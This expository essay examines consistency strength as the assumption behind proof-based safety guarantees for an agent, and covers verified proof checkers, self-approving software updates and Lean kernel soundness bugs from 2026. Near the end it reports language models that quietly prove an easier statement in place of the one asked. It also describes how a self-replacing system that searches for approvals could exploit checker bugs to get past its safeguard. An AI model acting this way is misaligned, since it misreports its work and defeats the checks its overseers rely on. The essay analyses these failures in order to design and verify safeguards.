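A designer who chooses the theory T also chooses the guarantee's condition, Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Logicians rank theories by consistency strength. A theory S ranks at or below T if the base theory proves that Con(T) implies Con(S), and in that case assuming Con(S) is no riskier than assuming Con(T).

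The ranking is most useful for weakening the condition on a safety guarantee. Some ambitious-looking theories are consistent if a much more modest theory is, so the owner of an agent that uses one of them only has to believe that the modest theory is consistent. The ranking is a poor measure of reliability because it doesn't show whether a theory's theorems are true or how probable a contradiction is.

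### From PRA to large cardinals

T ranks strictly above S if S ranks at or below T but not the other way round. The usual way to show this is to prove Con(S) in T. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, explains why this is enough when T is consistent and contains the base theory:

- Con(S) is a Π1 sentence, so a consistent T proves it only if it is true. PRA can carry out this argument, so it proves that Con(T) implies Con(S).
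- If PRA also proved that Con(S) implies Con(T), then T would prove Con(T), because it contains PRA and proves Con(S). By Gödel's second theorem, T would be inconsistent.

Each theory in the table proves that the one in the row above it is consistent.

| Theory | What it adds | How it proves the previous theory consistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRA | Functions computed with loops of preset length | |
| PA | Induction for every arithmetical property | It can define truth for the simple formulas that PRA uses |
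| Second-order arithmetic | Sets of numbers, one for each property its language can express | One such set contains the codes of all true sentences of arithmetic, including PA's theorems |
| ZFC | Sets of every kind | The numbers and all sets of numbers satisfy the axioms of second-order arithmetic |
| ZFC + an inaccessible cardinal | An infinite number too large for ZFC to prove that it exists | The sets built before the stage with that number satisfy ZFC |
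| ZFC + a measurable cardinal | A much larger infinite number | The sets built before that stage satisfy ZFC and include an inaccessible cardinal |

Set theorists call inaccessible and measurable cardinals "large cardinals", and they have studied many larger ones.

If T is consistent, T + Con(T) ranks strictly higher than T. When T + Con(T) is also consistent, this follows from the argument above, since T + Con(T) proves Con(T). But adding Con(T) to a consistent theory can produce an inconsistent one, as it does when T is PA + ¬Con(PA). The result still ranks higher than T, because all inconsistent theories share the highest rank. If U is inconsistent, PRA can verify the contradiction and so refutes Con(U). It follows that, for every theory S, PRA proves that Con(U) implies Con(S). Frege's system is inconsistent, so it ranks above ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

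The base theory has to be weak. ZFC proves both Con(PA) and Con(PA + Con(PA)), so over ZFC each sentence implies the other, and PA and PA + Con(PA) count as equiconsistent. Meadows (2025), in *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*, points out that the relation is trivial for all theories that the background theory can prove consistent.

### One action and two agents

Suppose the owner has a second tank. Let c be the action of handing it to a controller that uses PA, searches without limit and has the harmful action h on its list. PRA proves that c is safe if and only if PA is consistent.

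An agent that uses PRA never performs c, assuming that PA is consistent. To approve c, the agent would need a proof of Con(PA) in PRA. PA contains PRA, so PA would then prove its own consistency. An agent that uses ZFC performs c when its search reaches the proof, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

The ZFC agent's extra actions carry a risk because its guarantee depends on Con(ZFC). If ZFC is inconsistent, the agent may do something much worse than c. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 0.0001 chance that ZFC is inconsistent, a flood costs $10 million, and the risk from PRA is negligible. Using ZFC then adds at most $1,000 to the expected cost of floods, which is worthwhile if the additional actions bring in more than that.

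Designers who want the agent to perform c may be able to add one axiom to PRA instead of adopting all of set theory. PRA + Con(PA) proves in a few lines that c is safe. It ranks strictly below ZFC, because ZFC proves that all of this theory's axioms are true of the standard numbers. In general, designers should choose the lowest-ranked theory that proves the actions they need are safe.

No consistent theory proves every safe action safe. For example, an action that starts a program and floods the building if the program halts is safe only if the program never halts. If a consistent theory T proved every true claim that a program never halts, one could decide whether any given program halts by running it while searching for a T-proof that it doesn't. Turing's theorem rules this out. Hamkins applies the same argument to PA + Con(T) and concludes that no consistent theory bounds the consistency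 strength of the true claims of this kind. Moving to a theory of higher consistency strength therefore always makes more safe actions available, and designers have to decide how strong a theory to use.

The trade-off has exceptions, in which the agent gains actions without moving to a theory of higher consistency strength. Let ρ be the Rosser sentence for PA, a Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. Hamkins notes that PA + ρ is equiconsistent with PA. A controller that uses PA + ρ therefore performs some safe actions that the PA controller never performs, and its safety guarantee depends on no stronger a condition.

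### Replacing the condition with a weaker one

Suppose PRA proves that the agent behaves safely if T is consistent. If someone later proves in PRA that Con(S) implies Con(T), the guarantee also holds conditional on Con(S), without any change to the agent.

The continuum hypothesis (CH) says that every infinite set of real numbers is either the same size as the set of whole numbers or the same size as the set of all real numbers. In 1940 Gödel showed that adding CH to ZFC is no riskier than using ZFC alone. He defined the constructible sets, which are built in stages, with each stage adding the sets that can be defined in terms of earlier ones. ZFC proves that the axioms of ZFC + CH all hold if "set" is taken to mean "constructible set". A mechanical translation therefore turns any contradiction in ZFC + CH into one in ZFC. In 1963 Paul Cohen used a different method, forcing, to show that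 adding the negation of CH to ZFC is no riskier either.

Both methods leave arithmetic unchanged, so neither CH nor its negation gives ZFC any new theorems about numbers. Two tank controllers, one using ZFC + CH and the other ZFC + ¬CH, would eventually perform the same actions even though their theories contradict each other. But the designers must not combine the two theories, because an agent with the axioms of both would have an inconsistent theory.

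ACA0 is a theory about numbers and sets of numbers. For every property of numbers that can be expressed in arithmetic, it proves that the set of numbers with that property exists. Its arithmetical theorems are exactly those of PA, so logicians call it conservative over PA. Walsh (2022), in *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering*, uses this fact to show that the two theories give the same ranking when used as base theories. If ACA0 were inconsistent, it would prove 0=1, and since 0=1 is an arithmetical sentence, PA would prove it too. The owner of an agent that uses ACA0 therefore needs to assume only Con(PA).

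WKL0 is another theory of numbers and sets of numbers. Its main axiom, weak König's lemma, is that an infinite tree whose nodes each have at most two branches contains an infinite path. The theory proves that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum and that many differential equations have solutions, which would be useful to an engineer who describes the water level with such an equation. In the 1970s Harvey Friedman proved that every Π2 theorem of WKL0 is already a theorem of PRA, so Con(PRA) can replace the condition Con(WKL0). The owner would seem to gain nothing from an even weaker condition, because the guarantee is itself a theorem of PRA and she relies on PRA when she accepts it.

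Conservation results can transfer more than consistency. If PA is 1-consistent, then ACA0 is too, and we can also trust an agent that uses ACA0 when it proves that a lift eventually answers every call. Equiconsistency alone doesn't justify that trust, as the endless pump example for PA + ¬Con(PA) shows.

These reductions may not help when a controller has a cap on proof length, because its owner then assumes only that T has no short contradiction. Translating a proof from ZFC + CH into ZFC makes it only moderately longer, but the general method for translating ACA0 proofs into PA can turn a proof of a few thousand symbols into one too long to write down. The absence of short contradictions in PA therefore does not rule out a short one in ACA0.

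The consistency assumption behind a safety guarantee can also become weaker once the agent has acted. Any ZFC-proof uses finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves that each finite collection of its axioms is consistent. Hamkins and Meadows both rely on this fact. After the controller performs a, the owner can look up the proof that led to it and list the axioms used. The safety of a then depends only on the consistency of those axioms together with basic arithmetic, a theory that ranks strictly below ZFC. Before the controller acts, the owner doesn't know which axioms the proof will use, so the advance guarantee still needs Con(ZFC).

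Designers can use translation to check their own axioms. Suppose they add axioms about valves and pumps to ZFC. If they can write a simulation and prove in ZFC that its valves and pumps satisfy those axioms, then any contradiction in the enlarged theory translates into one in ZFC. The new axioms then add no risk of inconsistency, although they may still be false of the real equipment.

Finding a reduction can take decades. In 1937 W. V. Quine proposed an unusual set theory called New Foundations, and for most of its history no proof of its consistency was generally accepted. Meadows reports that it now has a computer-verified proof. In 1990, the owner of an agent built on New Foundations could not have said what the condition on the agent's safety guarantee required.

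### Where the ranking fails as a measure of reliability

Equiconsistent theories can differ in how many false theorems they have, as PA and the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) do.

Some theories can't be ranked against each other at all. Let η be the Rosser sentence for PA + Con(PA). Hamkins shows that PA + η and PA + ¬η are incomparable, assuming that PA + Con(PA) is consistent:

1. PA + Con(PA) does not prove η, so it has a model in which η is false. Since η is a Rosser sentence, some element of that model codes a proof of η from PA + Con(PA), and no smaller one codes a proof of ¬η.
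2. PA can verify this fact, from which ¬η follows. So in the model, "PA proves ¬η" is true.
3. Con(PA) is also true there. PA + ¬η is therefore consistent according to the model, while PA + η is not.
4. A similar model has the opposite result, so neither consistency statement implies the other.

η is true, so an agent using PA + η would be more reliable than one using PA + ¬η, but the ranking does not reflect this.

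Rank also depends on how a program lists the axioms, not only on which axioms it lists. Hamkins describes a "petulant" program that lists the axioms of ZFC but adds a contradiction if it finds one in a much stronger theory, such as ZFC + a measurable cardinal. If the stronger theory is consistent, the program lists exactly the axioms of ZFC. But its output is consistent only if the stronger theory is, so it has the stronger theory's rank. A controller that used this program would need a stronger consistency assumption for its safety guarantee than a ZFC controller would, but it would perform no additional actions.

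A "cautious" program does the reverse. It lists the axioms of ZFC but stops if the axioms listed so far yield a proof that ZFC is inconsistent, even if it hasn't found an actual contradiction. If ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, the program never stops and lists all of ZFC. Under the slightly stronger assumption that ZFC + Con(ZFC) doesn't prove its own inconsistency, the cautious version still ranks strictly below ZFC. Designers could build this precaution into a controller, but it protects them only if ZFC is inconsistent and the program finds the proof of inconsistency before it has listed the axioms that produce a contradiction. If the program stops only when it finds an actual contradiction, its theory has the same rank as ZFC.

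A "doubly cautious" program also stops if it finds a proof that ZFC + Con(ZFC) is inconsistent, and it ranks lower still. Continuing in this way gives an infinite descending sequence, under suitable consistency assumptions. Every program in this sequence lists the same axioms, whereas in the sequences built for successor agents, which also descend forever, the theories actually become weaker.

### Do natural theories line up?

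Most of these examples use self-reference or odd ways of listing axioms. In *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Walsh (2021) describes evidence that the theories mathematicians study for other reasons are pre-well-ordered by consistency strength. This means that any two can be compared, although ties are possible, and there are no infinite descending sequences. The pattern holds from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, including extensions that contradict each other.

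If this is right, designers who choose among established theories can always tell in principle which condition is weaker. Walsh makes a related claim that matters even more to them, which is that ordering natural theories by consistency strength coincides with ordering them by which Π1 sentences they prove. A controller that moved to a higher natural theory would then never lose a safe action.

A possible exception is PA with the slow consistency statement, the weakened form of Con(PA) mentioned earlier in connection with selector proofs. The statement is that each numbered fragment of PA is consistent if an extremely fast-growing function has a value at that fragment's number. Adding it to PA gives a new Π1 theorem, yet PA proves that the addition is no riskier than using PA alone. Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann regard the resulting theory as natural, but Walsh is not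 convinced. If it is natural, the two orderings do not coincide exactly even for natural theories.

The main difficulty is that nobody has defined "natural". Walsh studies rules for extending theories instead of single theories. Such a rule takes a sentence φ and returns another sentence, such as Con(PA + φ). It is monotone if a stronger input never gives a weaker output. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, proves that every computable monotone rule is, in the limit (roughly, once the input is strong enough), either as weak as adding nothing or as strong as adding the consistency statement. Adding Con(T) is therefore the smallest step that a uniform, monotone rule can take.

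Many natural theories can be approximated by repeating that step, which helps to explain why they line up. Starting from a suitable weak theory, repeating it ε0 times gives the Π1 theorems of PA, where ε0 is the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof. For PA + Con(PA), the number is ε0 × 2. The number of repetitions is then a measure of a theory's strength.

The result depends on monotonicity. Vladimir Shavrukov and Albert Visser found a non-monotone rule that always adds something, but less than consistency. The rule gives equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs.

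Walsh also has results about Π¹₁-soundness that do not require theories to be natural. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if its theorems of the form "for every set of numbers X, ..." are true, where the rest of the statement refers only to numbers and X. There is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA0 in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound, so every such extension has a rank. *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) also introduces variants of the strength orderings that are pre-well-ordered. But these orderings do not compare theories by consistency, which is all the tank's guarantee needs.

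Commonly studied theories seem to fall in a linear order by consistency strength, but Hamkins doubts that this shows anything deep. Set theorists produced many large cardinal axioms by strengthening earlier ones, so those axioms are ordered by construction. No one knows how some other theories compare, such as ZFC with one supercompact cardinal and ZFC with two strongly compact cardinals.

He also thinks that set theorists' methods bias the evidence. Set theorists usually compare theories by forcing or by restricting attention to certain sets, as Gödel did with the constructible sets. To show that S and T are incomparable, one needs a model in which S is consistent and T is not, and another in which the reverse is true. These models disagree about arithmetic. The usual methods leave arithmetic unchanged, so they alone cannot show that two theories are incomparable.

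His proposed counterexamples include statements of the form "there are n inaccessible cardinals", where n is the output of a particular program. If no theory settles which of two programs has the larger output, the corresponding statements can be incomparable. Meadows replies that these programs never halt on any real input. One can try to fix this by stipulating that a program that never halts stands for infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, but then finding out what an axiom requires means solving the halting problem. Meadows also argues that the comparison depends on nonstandard models, where the programs do halt and the statements mean something different.

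Hamkins considers the cautious version of ZFC natural because it is what sensible people would do. Meadows quotes the set theorist John Steel on what would happen after a proof of ¬Con(ZFC): "We'd say the ideas were wrong". Mathematicians would then rethink the whole system instead of keeping the axioms they had listed so far.

Steel seems right about mathematicians, but a controller has no one to rethink its axioms while it is running, so stopping automatically is a sensible design for it even if it describes mathematical practice poorly. Meadows admits that his replies are not decisive and that the vagueness of "natural" favours his side. He shows that a different ordering, which compares theories using only models with standard numbers and no infinite descents among their sets, is provably pre-well-ordered for all extensions of ZFC whose axioms a program can list. He calls this changing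 the subject, because the original claim was about another ordering.

Even a perfect ordering of natural theories would give little evidence about whether any of them is consistent. Reinhardt's axiom came from serious work in set theory, so it counts as natural by most standards, but it is inconsistent with the axiom of choice.

### From rank to probability

If S ranks at or below T and the owner accepts the proof of this, she should think T at least as likely to be inconsistent as S, because a contradiction in S would imply one in T. If the two are equiconsistent, she should think them equally likely to be inconsistent.

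The ranking doesn't show how much the probability of inconsistency rises from one theory to a higher one. Suppose the owner gives PA a 0.000001 chance of being inconsistent, ZFC a 0.0001 chance and ZFC + a measurable cardinal a 0.01 chance. If a flood costs $10 million, the expected loss is at most $10, $1,000 and $100,000 respectively. The ranking also allows someone else to give all three theories a chance close to 0.0001 because they think any flaw is probably in the basic idea of infinite sets of numbers.

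The number of steps between two theories doesn't measure the risk either. Hamkins shows that if S ranks strictly below T and both contain PA, another theory lies strictly between them, so there are infinitely many steps. PA + Con(PA) ranks strictly above PA, but moving to it adds no risk for someone who trusts PA because its axioms are true of the numbers. She can repeat the move a thousand times on the same grounds. A single new axiom about very large sets can be much riskier, because it depends on an idea that she has no earlier reason to believe.

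If a theory has been used for a long time without anyone finding a contradiction, that is also evidence that every theory lower in the ranking is consistent. For example, if ZFC + a measurable cardinal is consistent, so are ZFC, PA and PRA. But a contradiction in ZFC + a measurable cardinal would not by itself show that any of the other three is inconsistent. An owner whose controller uses PA can therefore count decades of work on large cardinals as evidence that PA is consistent, without depending on the consistency of the large cardinal axioms.

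## Proof checkers with machine-checked guarantees, and where their risk lies

Nobody has built the tank controller, but engineers use proof checkers, which do part of its job. A proof checker reads a proof and accepts or rejects it. A few checkers come with a theorem that they accept only valid proofs, given an assumption about their logic that the logic itself cannot prove.

The assumption that a proof checker's formal system is consistent has caused little trouble in practice. Proof checkers have accepted proofs of false statements many times, but mostly because of programming errors. Verified systems also fail because someone specified the wrong property or described the machine incorrectly. Consistency matters more for a system that approves its own replacements, because trusting each new version can require a stronger assumption than that version itself makes.

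### HOL Light's proof about itself

HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic (HOL), a theory of numbers, functions on numbers, functions of those functions and so on. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, can create a theorem. A bug elsewhere may stop HOL Light from finding a proof, but shouldn't make it accept an invalid one.

In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, reported two theorems that he had proved using HOL Light itself:

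- HOL with a new axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs build a model. Harrison defines HOL's formulas and ten rules of inference inside HOL, following the OCaml code closely. He then assigns each type of object a set and each expression a member of its type's set. He shows that the axioms are true in this model and that the rules preserve truth. Since "false" isn't true in the model, it can't be proved.

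The stronger assumption comes in when he looks for the sets. HOL starts with a type of truth values, which has two members, and a type of "individuals". For any two types, it also has the type of functions from one to the other. Without the axiom of infinity, one individual is enough. There are then 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those 4 to truth values, and so on. Every type is finite, so a single infinite set has room for all of them, and HOL with the axiom can prove that such a set exists.

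By the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals. There are then at least as many functions from individuals to truth values as there are sets of whole numbers, and each further step gives a larger infinity. HOL has all these types, but it doesn't prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I provides such a set, which is larger than the set of whole numbers and larger than the collection of all subsets of any smaller set.

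Harrison notes that ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists. Someone who accepts ZFC therefore needs no further assumption to conclude that HOL is consistent.

His other theorem needs no new axiom, but it concerns a logic too weak for most uses. It is still useful because, as he says, almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming variables, and those bugs produce contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity.

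For example, a function might take a truth value called x and return a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type α. The function ignores its input, so HOL proves that applying it to any truth value y gives the second x. HOL also lets a user replace α with the type of truth values. If the kernel does this without renaming either variable, the two become one and the function now returns its input. The theorem then becomes y = x for any truth values x and y, so true equals false. HOL Light's code detects the clash and renames a variable. Harrison proves that this works, which had been his main practical worry.

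He left out the rules for definitions and modelled OCaml only approximately. He also knew of a flaw in the real program, which was that OCaml's strings were mutable, so a program could alter the names inside a finished theorem.

A bug in HOL Light might have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison argues that a bug nobody had met elsewhere is unlikely to appear in just this proof. He adds that Isabelle, a checker with a similar logic but very different code, can recheck HOL Light's proofs.

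### Candle, MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Later work filled the gaps Harrison had left. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the rules for definitions and verified a kernel written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *Candle* (2025) builds on this work to present a complete clone of HOL Light. Its main theorem, proved in the HOL4 checker, is that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Because the theorem covers the program that runs, a flaw like the one in OCaml's strings would have blocked the proof.

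Here "valid" means true in every model of the axioms, and defining these models requires a universe of sets. The soundness proof for this version of HOL assumes that such a universe exists (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*). If HOL is consistent, HOL4 cannot prove this assumption, because it would then prove its own consistency. The assumption serves the same purpose as Harrison's axiom I.

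MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) concerns Rocq, a proof checker called Coq until 2025. In Rocq a proof is a kind of program, and checking the proof means checking the program's type. MetaRocq proves, in Rocq, that a type checker for a large part of Rocq's theory is correct. It assumes as an axiom that every well-typed program eventually finishes computing. This implies consistency, because a proof of a falsehood would be a program that must finish with a value of a type that has no values. So a consistent Rocq cannot prove the axiom. The guarantee that the verified checker always gives an answer also depends on this axiom, because the checker compares expressions by computing them.

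Lean is now the best-known proof checker among mathematicians. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check Lean's entire mathematics library and runs 20 to 50% slower than the official checker. Carneiro had earlier shown that an older version of Lean is consistent relative to ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for every n. This assumption has higher consistency strength than ZFC, whereas HOL's has lower. Lean 4 changed the theory enough that the old proof no longer applies directly.

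Formalising the theory exposed a mistake in Carneiro's earlier proof that every expression has only one type, up to equality. The proof sorted derivations into numbered levels and needed the result of substituting a level-j derivation into a level-i one to stay at the higher of the two levels, but the result can be at level i + j. The theorem is now a conjecture. Consistency can be proved without it, but proving the checker correct requires some version of it.

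The published version proves parts of the checker correct, and Carneiro reports that the work has already uncovered one soundness bug, which has been fixed. A 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, reports that large parts of the type checker have been verified, but some problems about the theory are still open. So Lean4Lean doesn't yet have a complete theorem like Candle's.

### An operating system that approves its own updates

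Fallenstein and Kumar had self-modifying systems in mind. Their software takes a sentence φ and proves in HOL4 that if φ is provable in HOL, then φ holds. By Löb's theorem HOL can't prove this for every φ without help, so they assume that there is an inaccessible cardinal:

1. The inaccessible cardinal provides a universe of sets, and with it a model of HOL.
2. The software constructs the model so that every symbol in φ means the same inside it as outside.
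3. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model, by the soundness theorem that Candle also relies on.
4. Since the symbols mean the same outside, φ holds.

This works even if φ is false, in which case the result is that HOL doesn't prove φ.

The guarantee covers only proofs of φ that use HOL's ordinary axioms, without the inaccessible cardinal that the trusting system assumes. If the proofs also assume an inaccessible cardinal, the system that trusts them must assume two, one larger than the other. In general, trusting proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals requires assuming n + 1.

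One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with an updated version. The simplest safe design requires a proof that the update is safe and checks that the update either leaves the approval mechanism unchanged or removes it. This design needs the reflection principle only once, however many updates follow. Updates that may change the approval mechanism are harder, because the new mechanism will in turn have to rely on its successor.

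Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v). If there are t + 1 of them, the system can conclude that any version it installs is safe for t updates, so the system itself is safe for t + 1. The argument uses one cardinal for each update, so the number of cardinals counts down as κ does in parametric polymorphism.

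To cover any number of updates, the designers must assume that for every t there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, though one set theorists often use. This is a lot to assume in order to protect one file. Christiano and Fallenstein's sequences of theories also allow endless replacement, and for goals of the form "this never happens" they need only the consistency of ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar's method needs a stronger assumption because it also transfers trust in other kinds of statement.

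Milawa is a checker that accepts a replacement when given a proof that the new version proves nothing the old one couldn't. Such replacements can make the system faster but not stronger, so no step needs a new assumption about sets. Consistency alone doesn't make this rule safe. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it proves that every sentence is provable in it. A checker using that theory with Milawa's rule would therefore approve any replacement, including one that accepts 0=1. A designer can avoid this by requiring an explicit primitive recursive function that translates each proof in the new version into a proof in the old one, along with a proof that the function works. The claim that it works is Π1, and a consistent theory proves such a claim only if it is true.

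### Proofs of falsehood

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, said in a mailing-list thread with Schmalz that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Harrison does mention one announcement that a prover had solved an open problem, but the supposed solution turned out to be the result of a bug.

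In a few cases the logic itself was inconsistent. Harrison reports that early versions of HOL let a definition mention a type that the defined constant did not. A user could define c as the statement "type α has only one member". The name c doesn't mention α, so it has to mean the same thing whatever α is. But c is true if α has one member and false if α is the type of truth values, which has two, so the logic could prove a contradiction.

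In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a subtler version of this problem in Isabelle. A user could introduce a constant c, define a type whose members are "true" and c, and then define c to mean that this type has more than one member. If c is true, the type has one member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed this one because it didn't track dependencies through types.

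Both flaws were in the rules for definitions, and the developers could fix them without giving up higher-order logic. Martin-Löf's theory with a type of all types remains the clearest case of a type theory whose foundations were inconsistent.

Errors in kernel code are more common, and Lean had several in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author, published a machine-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file, produced with AI assistance, relied on a kernel error, so the conjecture remains open. The kernel had failed to check an argument that disappears while certain type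 definitions are processed, and an ill-typed argument there makes it possible to prove anything.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces the developers' explanation. Nanoda did check the place that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Lean4Lean shared the kernel's bug because its code for these definitions was ported from the official code. The developers describe the kernel's bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

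Lean's notes of 10 August list five soundness fixes, including the two from July, and one further possible soundness problem. Two of the five fixed bugs affected even comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from an untrusted source, unless the user also ran an external checker. Lean's notes of 21 August describe two more bugs for which OpenAI's internal models had produced exploits. nanoda also accepted the bogus proof for one of them.

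The other bug allowed a proof of a falsehood even though the kernel had not accepted any false equation. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses an equality, which is normally harmless. But the kernel also stored earlier successes and combined them, so if it had already found that a equals b and b equals c, it would accept that a equals c, even where a fresh test would have failed. Both results were correct for the equality test, since a "no" meant only that it had found no equality. Another part of the kernel, however, relied on getting the same answer every time, and the exploit used the change in answer to derive the falsehood.

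Even a correctly written kernel can accept a false proof if the software it depends on has a bug. The August notes describe a counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, corrupt the kernel's data and lead to a proof of a falsehood. They also warn about errors in old versions of the library Lean uses for large whole numbers. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct because of a bug in a function that splits text strings, not in the kernel.

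Users can also add unsafe axioms. In 2013 Maxime Dénès and Daniel Schepler found that Coq became inconsistent with the added axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, which many users had thought harmless. The fault was in Coq's check that recursive programs terminate, which the developers then tightened. Verifying the kernel does not protect against a false axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar's software refuses user-added axioms for this reason.

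### Errors that no proof checker can catch

A correct checker also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Thomas, 2026) quotes an email from Derek Jones describing language models that replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are the same. In the tank example, a model could do this by proving only that the water stays below the rim for the first ten steps.

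The best count of such failures comes from a 2017 study in which Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. They didn't find any errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. These assumptions resemble the Gödel machine's false axiom about a faulty chip.

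Paulson therefore seems right about ordinary verification. In his 2006 conference slides on whether prover bugs matter, Harrison lists a similar position as "the robust view", which holds that such bugs are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results and that problems in specification and modelling are more likely. A consistency proof for Lean's theory would not have prevented any of the 2026 failures, and one for HOL would not make a description of a valve accurate. The owner of the tank controller should spend money on the model of the tank and on a verified checker before worrying about Con(T).

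### When the system approves its own replacements

Current self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rely on tests and have no theorem of this kind. Paulson's experience would be a poor guide to a system that did rely on proofs, because that experience comes from people who were trying to prove true statements and would have been suspicious of an absurd result.

A system that searches for approvable replacements is more like the people and models that attacked Lean in 2026. If one proposed replacement in 100,000 triggers a checker bug by accident, the chance that at least one of 100,000 proposals will do so is about 63%, and a search that rewards approval will trigger a bug sooner. One wrong approval may be enough to defeat the safeguard, since the new version need not contain a working checker. Running two checkers helps, but a proof can exploit a different bug in each,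 as the Collatz file did, and copied code can give both the same bug.

This is mainly an argument for verified checkers. If T is consistent and the checker is correct, the checker will never wrongly approve a proposal for a goal of the form "this never happens", however many proposals it is given. Designers can also find and remove a bug in the kernel before they switch the system on. For the consistency assumption, they can only choose a weaker theory or find better reasons to believe the assumption.

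Unlimited replacement makes that assumption stronger if the designers use Fallenstein and Kumar's method, but the increase is modest by the standards of set theory, since a Mahlo cardinal is far smaller than a measurable one. The risk from the specification probably grows more. Every replacement keeps the same definition of "safe", and if the designers forgot a second inlet, a system that keeps looking for better versions of itself has unlimited chances to find one that uses that inlet.
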